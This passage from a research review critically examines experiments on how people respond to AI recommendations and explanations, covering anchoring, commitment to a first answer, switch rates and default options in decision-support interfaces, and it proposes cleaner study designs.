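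The 2021 experiment with laypeople, which found no anchoring in its one-step arm, is a further reason for caution.

### A summary before or after the evidence

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied whether people read an AI summary of customer reviews before or after reading actual reviews. Such a summary is closer to an explanation than to a recommendation. They asked 278 adults in the United States to imagine buying four Amazon products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, participants read the description, then either the AI summary or four actual reviews, and then the other. After each stage, they rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

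The summaries gave reasons to like or dislike a product but did not tell people whether to buy it. The researchers made positive and negative versions by reversing the judgements in Amazon's own summaries, for example by changing a fast autofocus to a slow one. The reviews were also either positive or negative, and could contradict the summary. Each participant saw the two sources in the same order for all four products.

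When the summary came first, people moved further in the direction of what they read, by 0.25 points for attitude and 0.22 for purchase intent. These main order effects average the influence of the summaries and the reviews. The table shows the shift in attitude towards the summary alone, calculated from the coefficients of the paper's summaries-only model for a person with an average prior rating.

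| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Nearly all of the order effect comes from negative summaries. This may be because sellers' descriptions are flattering, so ratings started high and left little room for a positive summary to raise them.

The summary left attitudes unchanged in 55% of cases when it agreed with the reviews and in 46% when it contradicted them, compared with 43% and 23% for the reviews. These percentages combine both orders of presentation, but Wang and colleagues report that a summary shown after the reviews often prompted no revision. People also seemed unaware of the summary's influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had moved their rating more.

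The researchers interpret the order effect as anchoring on whatever people saw first. But anchoring alone should also have made reviews less influential when they came second, and it did not. A simpler explanation is that people learn less from a summary of reviews once they have read some reviews, while reviews still add detail to a summary. Sensible readers would then react more to an early summary than to a late one. This can't explain everything, because even a late summary of many customers' opinions should carry some weight against four reviews that contradict it.

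The published models also measure how much a person's rating changes immediately after each source. Comparing the final ratings in the two orders is a better test of anchoring, because by then everyone has read the same material. If people give lower final ratings when a negative summary comes before positive reviews than when it comes after them, the early summary has had a lasting effect. Otherwise, it only changed their ratings sooner.

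### Moving away from one's own estimate

Rosbach and colleagues studied 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images on their own. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The screen also showed example images and marked the cells the AI had detected, so the recommendation and explanation appeared together. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

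Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's unaided estimate, weighted 0.55, and the AI's, weighted 0.44. Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the expert's fell from 0.57 to 0.50. They conclude that experts anchor on the AI's estimate, and do so more when they are short of time.

Anchoring is a doubtful name for this shift. Research on advice mostly uses the same sequence of an unaided estimate, advice and a final estimate, which *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* calls the judge-advisor system. In that design, the shift measures how much weight people give to advice. People make their own estimate first, so anchoring on it would make the shift too small. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice, when moving halfway would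 generally have been sensible. By that standard, a weight of 0.44 is slightly too low.

After the two-week break, the experts had probably forgotten most of their earlier figures. The AI's estimate was on the screen when they looked at the images again, so it could have anchored them. To test this, the researchers would have needed another group who looked at each image again before seeing the AI's estimate.

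There is also a statistical problem, because the AI's figure and an expert's second estimate both depend on the true percentage of tumour cells. The AI's figure would therefore help to predict the second estimate, and receive some weight in the model, even if the expert ignored it. Time pressure makes the problem worse, because unaided estimates were less accurate under the countdown (an average error of 15.3 percentage points instead of 13.6) and a noisier first estimate predicts the second less well. The weight would then shift towards the AI even if the experts were no more influenced by it. A group that made both estimates without the AI would show how much of the 0.44, and of the rise from 0.41 to 0.48, comes from this statistical effect.

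The AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the experts' own and 0.30 when it was further away, so the experts did not follow it blindly. Some of this difference would also appear without AI, because people who look at an image a second time tend to correct an unusually bad first estimate.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the expert crossed that threshold to agree with the AI, which corrected 29 errors and introduced 38. New errors were equally frequent with and without the countdown. Yet the experts' estimates were more accurate on average with the AI, missing the true percentage by about 12 points instead of 14.

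### When following the AI makes people more accurate

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 wrist X-rays and gets 95 right. A doctor who sees its output from the start accepts 88 of the 95 correct answers and 4 of the 5 wrong ones. If the same doctor answers first and then sees the output, they accept 80 of the correct answers and 2 of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer means giving the right one, so seeing the output from the start raises the doctor's correct diagnoses from 83 to 89, while agreement with the AI rises from 82 cases to 92.

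*Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) describes anchoring as a shortcut that can become biased when the anchor is weak or people adjust too little from it. An AI that is right 95 times out of 100 is not a weak anchor, so the fact that its recommendation influenced someone's judgement is not enough to call the effect a bias.

The X-ray and the AI's output contain the same information whichever comes first, so a doctor who weighed them perfectly would give the same answers in both workflows. The difference between the two orders therefore shows that doctors weighed the information imperfectly in at least one workflow, but not which one. In the radiology experiment, the two-step group changed only 5% of the first answers that contradicted the AI's, so the gap between the groups may be due as much to reluctance to revise as to anchoring.

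The early flags seem to have made the radiologists readier to agree with the AI, but no worse at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. On the findings that radiologists seldom disagree about, the one-step group agreed with the AI in 96% of cases when it was right and 38% when it was wrong, compared with 94% and 34% for the two-step group. These rates give a d′, the measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, of about 2.1 for the one-step group and 2.0 for the two-step group, a negligible difference.

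It is hard to tell from accuracy whether that readiness helped. The AI was 94% accurate, the one-step group 91% and the two-step group 90%, while marking every finding as absent would have scored 93%. Of the findings that radiologists marked as present, 42% were real in the one-step group and 39% in the two-step group, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

An AI's output causes bias only if it influences people more than it should as evidence. The jump at 60% comes closest to showing this, because the flag depends entirely on the score displayed next to it and so gave the radiologists no further information about the dog. But the instructions included a warning that the scores might not be true probabilities, and a radiologist unsure how to interpret 61% could reasonably use the flag to decide a close case.

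A cleaner test would, like the wheel of fortune experiment, use a random value. Doctors would see a recommendation that they know a computer has picked at random, either before or after they study the X-ray. Any shift towards it would be a bias, and a larger shift when the recommendation came first would show that the order matters. The researchers could also place a coloured patch at random, with or without a recommendation, to test whether the explanation has an effect of its own.

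## Commitment to an answer already given

The eight veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output changed only 5% of the answers it contradicted. They may have been committed to their first answers, since changing a recorded answer means admitting a mistake. But people also keep an answer because they are right, because they distrust the AI, or because they respond slowly to any new evidence.

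### Escalation in the strict sense

Escalation of commitment means putting more money, time or effort into a course of action after learning that it is failing, partly because one chose it. Staw first reported it in 1976. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) describes the case he used. Participants play a manager at a fictional company with two struggling divisions and choose which one will receive research money. Five fictional years later, the accounts show that the chosen division is losing more than before. Participants then decide how much of a further sum, often 20 million, to give it.

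Other participants make only the later decision, after reading that a predecessor chose the division. They see the same losses but have no earlier choice of their own to defend. Nobody can say what the right amount to give would be, so the evidence for escalation is that people who chose the division usually give it more than people who inherited the choice.

This evidence has two weaknesses. The money is imaginary, and people who choose a division probably liked its prospects better to begin with. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported in 2009 that the effect of responsibility disappeared once they accounted for these preferences.

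Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023) dealt with both problems in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* by using a poker-like card game with real payouts. In their second experiment, 49 people at a German university saw their own two cards, their opponent's two cards and three of the five shared cards. They could pay 50 of their 150 points to reveal the fourth shared card. They could then keep the remaining 100 points or pay them to see the fifth card and compare hands. A win paid 300 points, so the second payment was worthwhile only if the chance of losing was below two-thirds.

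In a third of the rounds, players made the first investment themselves. In the rest, a computer made it, either at random or whenever the odds were favourable, and players knew which method it used. Before the game, players had said whether they would invest in each possible starting hand.

At the same risk of losing, players were most likely to pay again if they had made the first investment themselves, less likely if the computer had chosen it well, and least likely if the computer had chosen it at random. A preference for the starting hand also made them more likely to continue, but responsibility for the first investment had an additional effect. An online experiment with 80 people showed the same pattern, and people also invested more readily when the game presented outcomes as losses instead of gains.

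Players who were responsible for the initial choice reinvested more in both good and bad hands. They wasted points on hands they would probably lose. But sticking with a decision was not always an error, because it also kept them from abandoning hands worth playing, which they did too often when the computer had made the choice.

Preference could still explain some of the apparent effect of responsibility. Players who invest in a hand probably like it more, on average, than those who only said "yes" to it earlier, and a yes-or-no question can't measure that difference. Negrini and colleagues (2020) found no effect of responsibility in another experiment with real money, possibly because participants knew too little about their chances when they first invested.

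### How responsible people treat new evidence

An AI explanation shown after a first answer is new evidence about a decision already made. A person who wants to defend the decision could avoid the evidence, or read it and judge it unfairly. Schultze and colleagues tested both possibilities with versions of Staw's company case.

They found no sign of avoidance in three experiments, contrary to a well-known 1987 study by Conlon and Parks that had only 12 people in each condition. In one of the three, 204 people could read up to six of twelve expert reports, and half of the twelve recommended further investment. People responsible for the failing division read reports for and against in almost equal numbers, as did everyone else. Those responsible still gave the division more money, 10.0 million euros on average against 8.6 million from the others.

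In the next experiment, 164 people rated the reports for credibility, relevance and the author's expertise, on scales from 0 to 10. The researchers compared these ratings with those of outsiders who had no investment decision to make. The ratings of people responsible for the original investment leaned 0.40 points towards further investment, while those of the other participants hardly leaned either way. This difference statistically accounted for about a third of the link between responsibility and reinvestment.

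A further experiment with 204 people leaves some doubt about who was biased. The two groups' ratings again differed by about half a point, but the responsible group's ratings were close to the outsiders', while the other group's leaned towards withdrawal. The researchers suggest that the outsiders' ratings were a slightly skewed baseline. They also varied the quality of the reports. Convincing arguments for investment raised the average amount people gave from 7.5 to 9.8 million euros, and convincing arguments against it lowered the average from 9.7 to 7.7 million.

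By analogy, a doctor who has recorded "no fracture" might look at the AI's coloured patch as readily as a colleague who has not yet given an answer, but find it less convincing. Making the explanation easier to access would not help with that, but a better explanation might, since even people with a stake in the decision seem to respond to good arguments.

### Other reasons to keep an answer

The two-step workflow has few of the defining features of escalation of commitment. The doctor has spent perhaps a minute on the X-ray and does not have to commit anything more to the diagnosis. The AI's disagreement offers a second opinion but does not show that the diagnosis is failing. A wish to justify the first answer may still play a part, but other explanations need ruling out first.

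People discount advice by giving their own opinion more weight than an equally good opinion from someone else. This may be because they know their own reasons but not the other person's, in which case an explanation should help. People can discount advice even when they have no failing project to defend and no wish to save face.

Another is conservatism, a term the psychologist Edwards used in 1968 for the tendency to revise beliefs in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants. The warranted amount is calculated with Bayes's theorem, the rule in probability theory for updating a belief. Conservatism can affect people who have never announced an answer and whose evidence is not advice.

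The doctor may also be right to keep the answer. Suppose the AI is correct on 80% of X-rays, whether or not there is a fracture, and its mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's. The doctor answers "no fracture" with confidence c, and the AI disagrees. Bayes's theorem gives:

odds that the AI is right = (1 − c) / c × 0.8 / 0.2

A doctor who was 70% sure should now put the probability that the AI is right at 63% and switch, while one who was 90% sure should put it at 31% and keep the original answer. If doctors judge their own confidence accurately, they should switch whenever they are less than 80% sure, because the AI is right 80% of the time.

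Now suppose the doctor who was 70% sure raises the probability of a fracture from 30% to 45%. This revision is too small, and the answer remains "no fracture". A record of only the yes-or-no answer would look the same if the doctor had ignored the AI altogether, or had been 90% sure and kept the answer for good reason.

### Comparing switch rates

The switch rate after a disagreement was about 5% among the radiologists, 34.7% in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, and 43.6% in Experiment 2 by Kokje and colleagues, where people matched photographs of faces. It was 42.9% in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, where people predicted which students would drop out. This study and the Spillner experiment come from the same research group and may share data, so their rates may not be independent.

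How often people should change their answer to match the AI's depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with them, which can be very different from how often it is right overall. The radiologists were therefore not necessarily the most stubborn.

| | Dog X-rays | Student outcomes | Face matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, all cases | 94% | 73% | 92.5% |
| AI right, disagreements only (calculated) | about two-thirds | about 64% | 64% |
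| Switch rate | 5% | 42.9% | 43.6% |
| Switch rate when the AI was right | not available | 48% | 59% |
| Switch rate when the AI was wrong | not available | 34% | 16% |

The face-matching AI was almost always right, but most of its correct answers were on pairs that people also got right. The switch rate excludes those pairs because it counts only disagreements. When the face-matching AI and people disagreed, it was no more reliable than the AI that predicted student outcomes, which was much less accurate overall.

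The last two columns also show that switch rate is a poor measure of judgement. People switched equally often in both experiments, but those matching faces were far better at choosing when to switch. Their d′ was about 1.2, compared with 0.4 for those predicting student outcomes.

The radiologists' 5% rate of switching does look too low for accuracy, since the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of their disagreements, but this doesn't show that commitment was the cause. In well over half of the disagreements, a radiologist had marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, so switching meant withdrawing something they believed they had seen. A radiologist may reasonably prefer a false alarm to a missed finding. Each X-ray also had 33 answers to reconsider, and a flag with a score of 61% is weak evidence against "absent".

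A specialist's confidence in a first answer can rest on years of practice, whereas most people have little basis for predicting whether a stranger will finish university. If the two groups switch answers at different rates, the reason could be expertise, stubbornness or both.

### Do people read the explanation before they switch?

The student experiment also recorded how long people took over each answer. Participants saw a table with a Portuguese university student's grades, credits, family background and tuition debts, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. They then saw the AI's recommendation together with any explanation, and gave a final answer. They did this for 15 students without learning which answers were correct. Everyone in the analysis followed this order, so the experiment compared explanation formats, not the timing of the recommendation or explanation.

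Of the 283 people in the analysis, 72 saw only the recommendation. The others also saw how much each piece of information had counted towards it, shown as coloured highlighting in the table (74 people), a bar chart (63) or written text (74).

| Format | Time taken over the final answer, compared with no explanation | Odds of switching, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 1.9 times | 1.5 times (not significant) |
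| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times |
| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times |

Even so, half of all final answers took less than six seconds. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the answer that was clearly wrong, and 87% of those tested failed to follow it. This is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems, because the case was the easiest one and the AI agreed with every participant's first answer. People generally spent about half as long on the AI's output when it agreed with them as when it disagreed.

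People changed their minds most often with the formats that took longest to read. But once the researchers accounted for format, people who spent longer on the AI's output were only slightly more likely to switch, and that difference could be due to chance. The data therefore don't show that careful reading changed people's minds. Text takes longer to take in than highlighting, but it may also look more authoritative.

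The large effect of text applies to people with no previous experience of AI. They switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73.3% of the time) as when it was right (76.7%). People with AI experience switched 36.9% of the time when it was wrong and 51.1% when it was right. For them, the text raised the odds of switching by a factor of only about 1.8. All these estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the factor of 6.5 runs from 2.0 to 21.7.

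A more basic problem with comparing the formats is that the researchers tested them in two rounds. In the first round, people saw either no explanation or highlighting, and the researchers scripted the recommendations. In the second, people saw text or a bar chart, and the recommendations came from a real statistical model. Only the two second-round formats had a significant effect on switching. Some of their apparent advantage could therefore come from the different AI, which may have made its mistakes on different students.

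Each doubling of the time people took over their first answer lowered their odds of switching answers by 13% to 18%, depending on which logarithm the researchers used. They suggest that people became attached to choices they had thought about in detail.

First answers that took more than 20 seconds were correct 64.6% of the time, and those that took less than two seconds 65.4%. This similar accuracy makes attachment a more plausible explanation, but people who think longer could still have better reasons for their answer. They probably spend longer on difficult students, and getting 65% of those right may take better reasoning than getting 65% of the easy ones right. Separating the two explanations would require randomly assigning how long each person studies a case before answering.

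### A first answer made by someone else

The experiments on escalation compare people who made the first choice with people who inherited it. In the experiments with radiologists, face matching and student outcomes, every participant in a two-step workflow revised their own answer, so the results can't show how much it mattered that the answer was theirs.

In a version with wrist X-rays, one group of doctors would enter their own first answers. A second group would study the same X-rays and see an answer already entered by a colleague. The experimenters would copy each colleague's answer from a doctor in the first group, so that both groups started from the same answers to the same cases. Both groups would then see the same AI recommendation and explanation, and could keep or change the answer on the screen.

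If doctors changed their own answers less often than inherited ones, that would suggest commitment, but preference could also explain it. A doctor who disagreed with the colleague would drop the inherited answer even without the AI. Doerflinger and colleagues handled this problem by asking for preferences in advance. The doctors could judge all the X-rays some weeks earlier, and the analysis could include only cases where the answer on the screen matched the doctor's earlier opinion. Giving that opinion is itself a small commitment, though a few weeks should weaken it.

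Half of each group should see the recommendation without an explanation. If the explanation narrowed the gap between own and inherited answers, it would be helping doctors overcome their commitment. If it widened the gap, they would be judging the explanation more harshly when it contradicted their own answer, as the biased ratings observed by Schultze and colleagues would suggest.

A strict test of escalation would require more than this. The doctor would have to act on the diagnosis, for example by starting treatment for a sprain, and then learn that the patient was getting worse. The AI would then recommend a different diagnosis and explain why. The test would compare how much doctors who had made the original diagnosis put into the failing treatment with how much doctors who had taken over the patient did. None of the three AI experiments on radiology, faces and student outcomes includes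 these steps, so their switch rates are not evidence for or against strict escalation.

### Advice before or after a financial estimate

An experiment that varies the order can at least show whether people who answer first end up further from the AI's answer. *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, a master's thesis at the University of Georgia (Joaquin, 2023), reports such an experiment with 183 online workers. They played venture capitalists and estimated each start-up's chance of success from ratings of its leadership, technology, market and competitors. They practised on 18 companies with feedback, then judged nine without it.

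The AI's advice was a percentage with no explanation, so the experiment varied the timing of only the recommendation.

| Group | People | Average distance of final estimate from the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 59 | 20.7 points |
| Own estimate first, then advice | 60 | 18.6 points |
| Advice shown with the company profile | 64 | 12.7 points |

People who saw the advice from the start gave final estimates significantly closer to it than people who answered before seeing it or people who received no advice. The group that answered first did not end up significantly closer to the advice than the no-advice group. If these two groups' first estimates were similar, seeing the AI's figure moved the answer-first group's estimates only about a tenth of the way towards it.

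Joaquin attributes this to anchoring, with the answer-first group anchoring on their own estimates and the other group on the advice. The design can't show how much each kind of anchoring contributed. The answer-first group also saw a reminder of their original estimate with the advice, which may have encouraged them to keep that estimate.

The thesis measures accuracy by distance from the AI's figure. That is legitimate here because the figure was the exact probability from the formula behind the companies, although participants heard that the AI was 80% accurate. But anyone who simply copied the AI would have got a perfect score. The experiment therefore shows that early advice brought people closer to a correct figure, but it doesn't show whether they would have resisted a wrong one.

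The aim of the thesis was to reduce conservatism, and the no-advice group's results help to separate it from commitment. These people's estimates were generally too high for companies with less than a 40% chance of success and too low for those with more than 60%. They had no earlier answer to defend, so commitment can't be the reason. (Conservatism may not be the reason either, since occasional random guesses would also pull average estimates towards the middle.)

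The thesis gives the average revision in the answer-first group as 12.72%, which looks like a mistake. The figure is almost exactly the other advice group's average distance from the AI, and revisions that large are hard to reconcile with final estimates only two points closer to the AI than those of people without advice.

In the 2021 experiment on predicting whether offenders would be rearrested, by contrast, laypeople who answered first finished closer to the tool's estimate than those who saw the estimate from the start. A single thesis with about 60 people per group is not enough to overturn that result, and the tasks differed in many ways.

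### Explaining why the AI's answer is better than one's own

An ordinary explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer without addressing the answer the person already had in mind. A doctor who has already diagnosed a sprain may want to know why the AI's answer is "fracture" rather than "sprain". A contrastive explanation makes this comparison, and it might persuade someone who would otherwise keep their first answer.

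Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested such explanations with 628 people in the United States. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was 62, exercised little, and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. In a contrastive explanation, pilates was the better choice because it would do more for her flexibility, although resistance training might build more muscle.

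Participants judged five characters on their own, then 14 in one of five conditions, then another five on their own. The AI was right for 10 of the 14 characters. The researchers measured learning by scores on the final five, adjusted for performance on the first five.

| Condition | Correct on the final five | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | none possible |
| Ordinary explanation, shown with the case | 39% | 58% |
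| Contrast with a common human answer, shown with the case | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random answer, shown with the case | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer, shown after it | 43% | 59% |

The recommendation and explanation always appeared together. In the last condition, both came after the person's first answer. If that answer matched the AI's, the person saw an ordinary explanation supporting it.

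People learned most from the contrast with a common human answer, significantly more than from an ordinary explanation. They also learned more from the contrast with their own first answer than with no AI, but not significantly more than from an ordinary explanation. Those who received this second contrast felt less competent and less connected to the AI than people in the other AI conditions.

Answering first did not reduce overreliance, which was 59%, compared with 58% for both the ordinary explanation and the contrast with a common answer. In earlier studies, people followed fewer wrong recommendations when an ordinary explanation came after they had given their own answer. The researchers suggest that their result differed because their contrastive explanations were more persuasive. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, the explanation gave the person reasons to think their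 correct answer was worse.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because no group gave a first answer and then saw an ordinary explanation. The results therefore can't show whether the contrastive content cancelled a benefit of answering first or whether answering first had no benefit in this task.

The choice of wrong recommendations may also have hidden a benefit of answering first. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the wrong exercise that a model of human choices rated most popular. Some people in the answer-first condition must have chosen that exercise before they saw the AI's output. Their final answers count as overreliance, but asking for a first answer can't prevent mistakes that people make on their own.

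Commitment to a first answer was evidently too weak to make people ignore the AI. Participants without AI support chose the best exercise about 30% of the time, while those who answered first and then saw the AI's output ended up choosing it 57% of the time. Learning can't explain the whole gain, since the same people got only 43% right on the final five questions. Many of them must have switched from a wrong first answer to the AI's correct one.

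The explanation may not have been what persuaded them. They were laypeople facing a hard choice between seven options, and a bare recommendation might have been enough. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, accuracy rose when people saw the recommendation after giving a first answer, and did not rise further when they saw the explanation. An experiment to test whether a contrastive explanation can overcome commitment would need all participants to answer first, then show one group only the recommendation, a second group the recommendation with an ordinary explanation, and a third the recommendation with a contrastive one. The contrastive explanation would have to increase switching more when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

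## Default bias in how explanations are offered

After a doctor records "no fracture", the AI recommends "fracture present". The form still has "no fracture" selected, and the doctor submits it unchanged. The reason may be commitment to the first answer or default bias, the tendency to keep whatever option results from doing nothing.

### The status quo experiments

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. One question asked students to imagine they had inherited money from a great uncle and had to choose among four investments. Some read that the inheritance was cash. Others read that much of it was already in one of the four investments and that they could move it at no significant cost. When the inheritance was cash, 32% of students chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% when much of it was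 already in those bonds and 21% when much of it was in another investment.

From all the questions of this kind, the researchers estimated that an option half of people would otherwise choose over a single alternative is chosen by 59% when it is the status quo and by 41% when the alternative is. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with 311 and then 316 online participants. They found good support for the bias in three questions and little in the fourth, about the colour of a car on order. They suggest that changing the colour involves no expense or inconvenience and its result is known, whereas people may have imagined such burdens in the other questions, such as having to move house for a new job. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be a reasonable reluctance to accept expense or inconvenience for an uncertain result.

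The great uncle chose the investment, so the students had no earlier choice of their own to defend, which distinguishes default bias from commitment. Anchoring differs from default bias because it doesn't require a default. The number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune influenced people's estimates, but it wouldn't have become their answer if they had said nothing.

The three effects overlap, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser count anchoring and commitment among the possible causes of status quo bias. In another of their questions, students divided scarce water between a town and its farmers, knowing how much the previous commissioner had given the town. That amount was both the status quo and a number to adjust from. Students gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous allocation was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000.

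The students had to tick a box on this questionnaire even to keep the status quo, while a doctor can keep a preselected answer on a screen without touching it. Psychologists call the preference for inaction over action omission bias, and Xiao and colleagues treat it as separate from status quo bias. Both biases could make a doctor more likely to keep a preselected answer.

### Three defaults in an AI interface

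Designers of AI decision support have to decide whether the AI's output appears without the person asking for it, whether the form preselects the AI's answer, and whether a two-step workflow prefills the second step with the person's first answer.

| Default | What happens if the doctor does nothing | Likely effect on the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation both hidden | Doctor decides without the AI | Closer to the doctor's unaided answer |
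| Only the explanation hidden | Doctor decides with a bare recommendation | Depends on the explanation |
| AI's answer preselected | Doctor submits the AI's answer | Closer to the AI's answer |
| First answer filled in at the second step | Doctor submits the first answer again | Further from the AI's answer if they disagree |

Hiding only the explanation could increase or decrease reliance on the AI. If the explanation is persuasive whether or not the AI is right, fewer people will follow the AI when the explanation is hidden. If the explanation would have exposed a mistake, like the highlighted path that ran into the wall of a maze, hiding it will increase overreliance.

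The effect of a default is easy to mistake for anchoring or commitment. Suppose a researcher compares a one-step form that preselects the AI's answer, "fracture present", with a two-step form that fills in the doctor's own answer, "no fracture". Final answers agree with the AI more often on the one-step form. Doctors who pressed "submit" without thinking about the recommendation would produce this result, so it isn't enough to show that doctors anchored on the recommendation in one workflow or were committed to their first answers in the other.

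The researcher could isolate the effect of the default on the one-step form by showing every doctor the AI's answer above the buttons but preselecting it for only half of them. Both halves would see the same recommendation and explanation at the same time, so anchoring should affect them equally. In the two-step workflow, the researcher could show every doctor their own first answer above the buttons and preselect it for only half. Both halves would then have an answer to defend, and would differ only in what happens if a doctor does nothing.

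### A form that starts at "no"

Fogliato and colleagues' form for veterinary radiologists is a hard case because all 33 findings were set to "no" by default in both workflows. The workflows differed only in when the radiologists saw the AI's recommendations and confidence scores.

The AI flagged 11% of the findings, so a radiologist who left every answer at the default "no" would have agreed with it on the other 89%. The two-step group reached the same agreement rate by studying the X-rays. Radiologists in both groups did change some answers, marking about 14% of findings as present. But they left about 28 findings per dog at "no", and the final answers don't show whether a radiologist had ruled out each of these or never considered it.

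This affects how to interpret the few revisions in the two-step group, who changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output. If a radiologist overlooked a finding, the form recorded "no" as their first answer and kept it as the final answer unless they changed it. An unchanged "no" can therefore look like commitment to a first judgement when the radiologist never made one.

The same default could produce a result that looks like anchoring. Suppose radiologists who see the flags from the start examine the flagged findings, judge them on their merits, and leave many of the others at "no". They will mark far more findings just above the AI's 60% threshold than just below it. Both workflows started from the same default, so the default could explain the difference between them only in combination with the early flags, which showed one group where to look while most of the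 form was still untouched.

Leaving every finding blank at the start would make the record clearer, but each radiologist would then have to enter 1,320 answers for the 40 X-rays, most of them "no". It would take less work to leave a few randomly chosen findings blank on each X-ray and check whether radiologists mark those as present more often.

### A first answer already filled in

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied an AI that sometimes withholds its advice. They analysed the answers of 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. People first chose an option unaided. The AI then displayed an explanation that ended in a recommendation, and the question appeared again with their first choice already filled in, which they could confirm or change.

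One group received advice on every decision. The other group read beforehand that the AI would advise selectively, and on two of the eight decisions they saw only a message that no advice was available. The recommendation and explanation always appeared together after the first answer, so the experiment did not vary their order or the pre-filled answer.

On the last two decisions, the AI gave both groups advice and always recommended something other than the person's own choice, so accepting the advice meant switching. Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, the switch rate was 38.2% in the group with constant advice and 53.3% in the group with selective advice. Among the other 340, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

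People evidently switched often despite the pre-filled answer. It may still have stopped some of them from switching, but measuring that would require another group that entered its second answer on a blank form.

There is some reason to expect a strong default effect here. Each question had two good options, and if a person chose one, the AI recommended the other at the end. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that the status quo had less influence on people with stronger preferences, so it should matter most when two options are nearly tied. However, people who kept a good answer because the alternative was no better were not making a mistake.

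Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result for self-rated experts to the mental effort of weighing constant advice against one's own judgement, which tires people and leads them to accept less advice. The pre-filled answer may be part of the reason, because someone who stops thinking about the advice and presses "confirm" keeps their own choice. If the form had filled in the AI's recommendation instead, the same fatigue might have led people to accept more advice.

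### Recommendations on request

Kokje and colleagues varied a default in two experiments with the same face-matching task as their Experiment 2. In Experiment 1a, 80 people each judged 160 pairs of photographs. For half of the pairs, the AI's recommendation ("match" or "mismatch") was visible from the start. For the other half, it stayed hidden unless the person pressed a key. Neither condition included an explanation.

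In a study by Kokje and colleagues, people asked for the explanation in 26.5% of the trials in which it was hidden. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two displays. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct answer were 13% lower with the on-demand display, a difference that was only just significant. When the AI was wrong, which happened on only 12 of the 160 pairs, the odds were about 40% higher with the on-demand display, but this difference was not significant.

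Because there were only two possible answers, these results also show how often people agreed with the AI. Across all trials, including those in which people never saw the recommendation, the on-demand display therefore made people agree less often with correct recommendations and perhaps with wrong ones.

The low rate of requests may reflect default bias, or people may have had no use for the recommendation on most pairs. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had a similar problem when they asked students to lease aircraft for an imaginary airline two years in a row. In one version, about four in five students repeated their first choice, but some may have preferred that fleet in both years. The researchers therefore compared these students with others who received the same economic forecast in the first year, before they had any fleet to keep. They found significant signs of bias in only two of four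 versions.

The equivalent test for an AI display would add a group who see the recommendation unless they press a key to hide it. If this group left it visible in, say, 90% of trials, while people who had to press a key to see it did so in only 27%, most of that gap would be due to the default. In Experiment 1a, nobody could hide a visible recommendation.

Along with the default, the experiment also changed when people saw the recommendation. People who pressed the key had already looked at the faces, while the others had the recommendation from the start. A group who saw it appear automatically after a few seconds would help separate the effect of the delay from the effect of having to ask.

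### A similarity rating on request

Experiment 1b kept the recommendation visible for all 77 participants and varied only the display of a similarity rating, the AI's percentage estimate of how alike the two faces were. The AI classed any pair rated above 60% as a match. The rating is an explanation only in the broad sense, because it gave no reasons. At most, a rating near 60% could show that the AI's decision was close.

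For half of the pairs, the rating appeared together with the recommendation. For the rest, people had to press a key to see it, which they did in 12.6% of trials. They pressed it more often when the recommendation was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%). Accuracy did not differ significantly between automatic and on-request ratings, either overall or for correct and wrong recommendations separately.

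The differences are larger when the on-demand trials are split by whether people made a request. The table shows the chance of a correct answer for an average person and an average pair of faces, calculated from the published regression coefficients.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **1a: recommendation always visible** | 96% | 69% |
| 1a: recommendation hidden, person asked | 97% | 62% |
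| 1a: recommendation hidden, person did not ask | 94% | 81% |
| **1b: rating always visible** | 95% | 65% |
| 1b: rating hidden, person asked | 94% | 63% |
| 1b: rating hidden, person did not ask | 96% | 69% |

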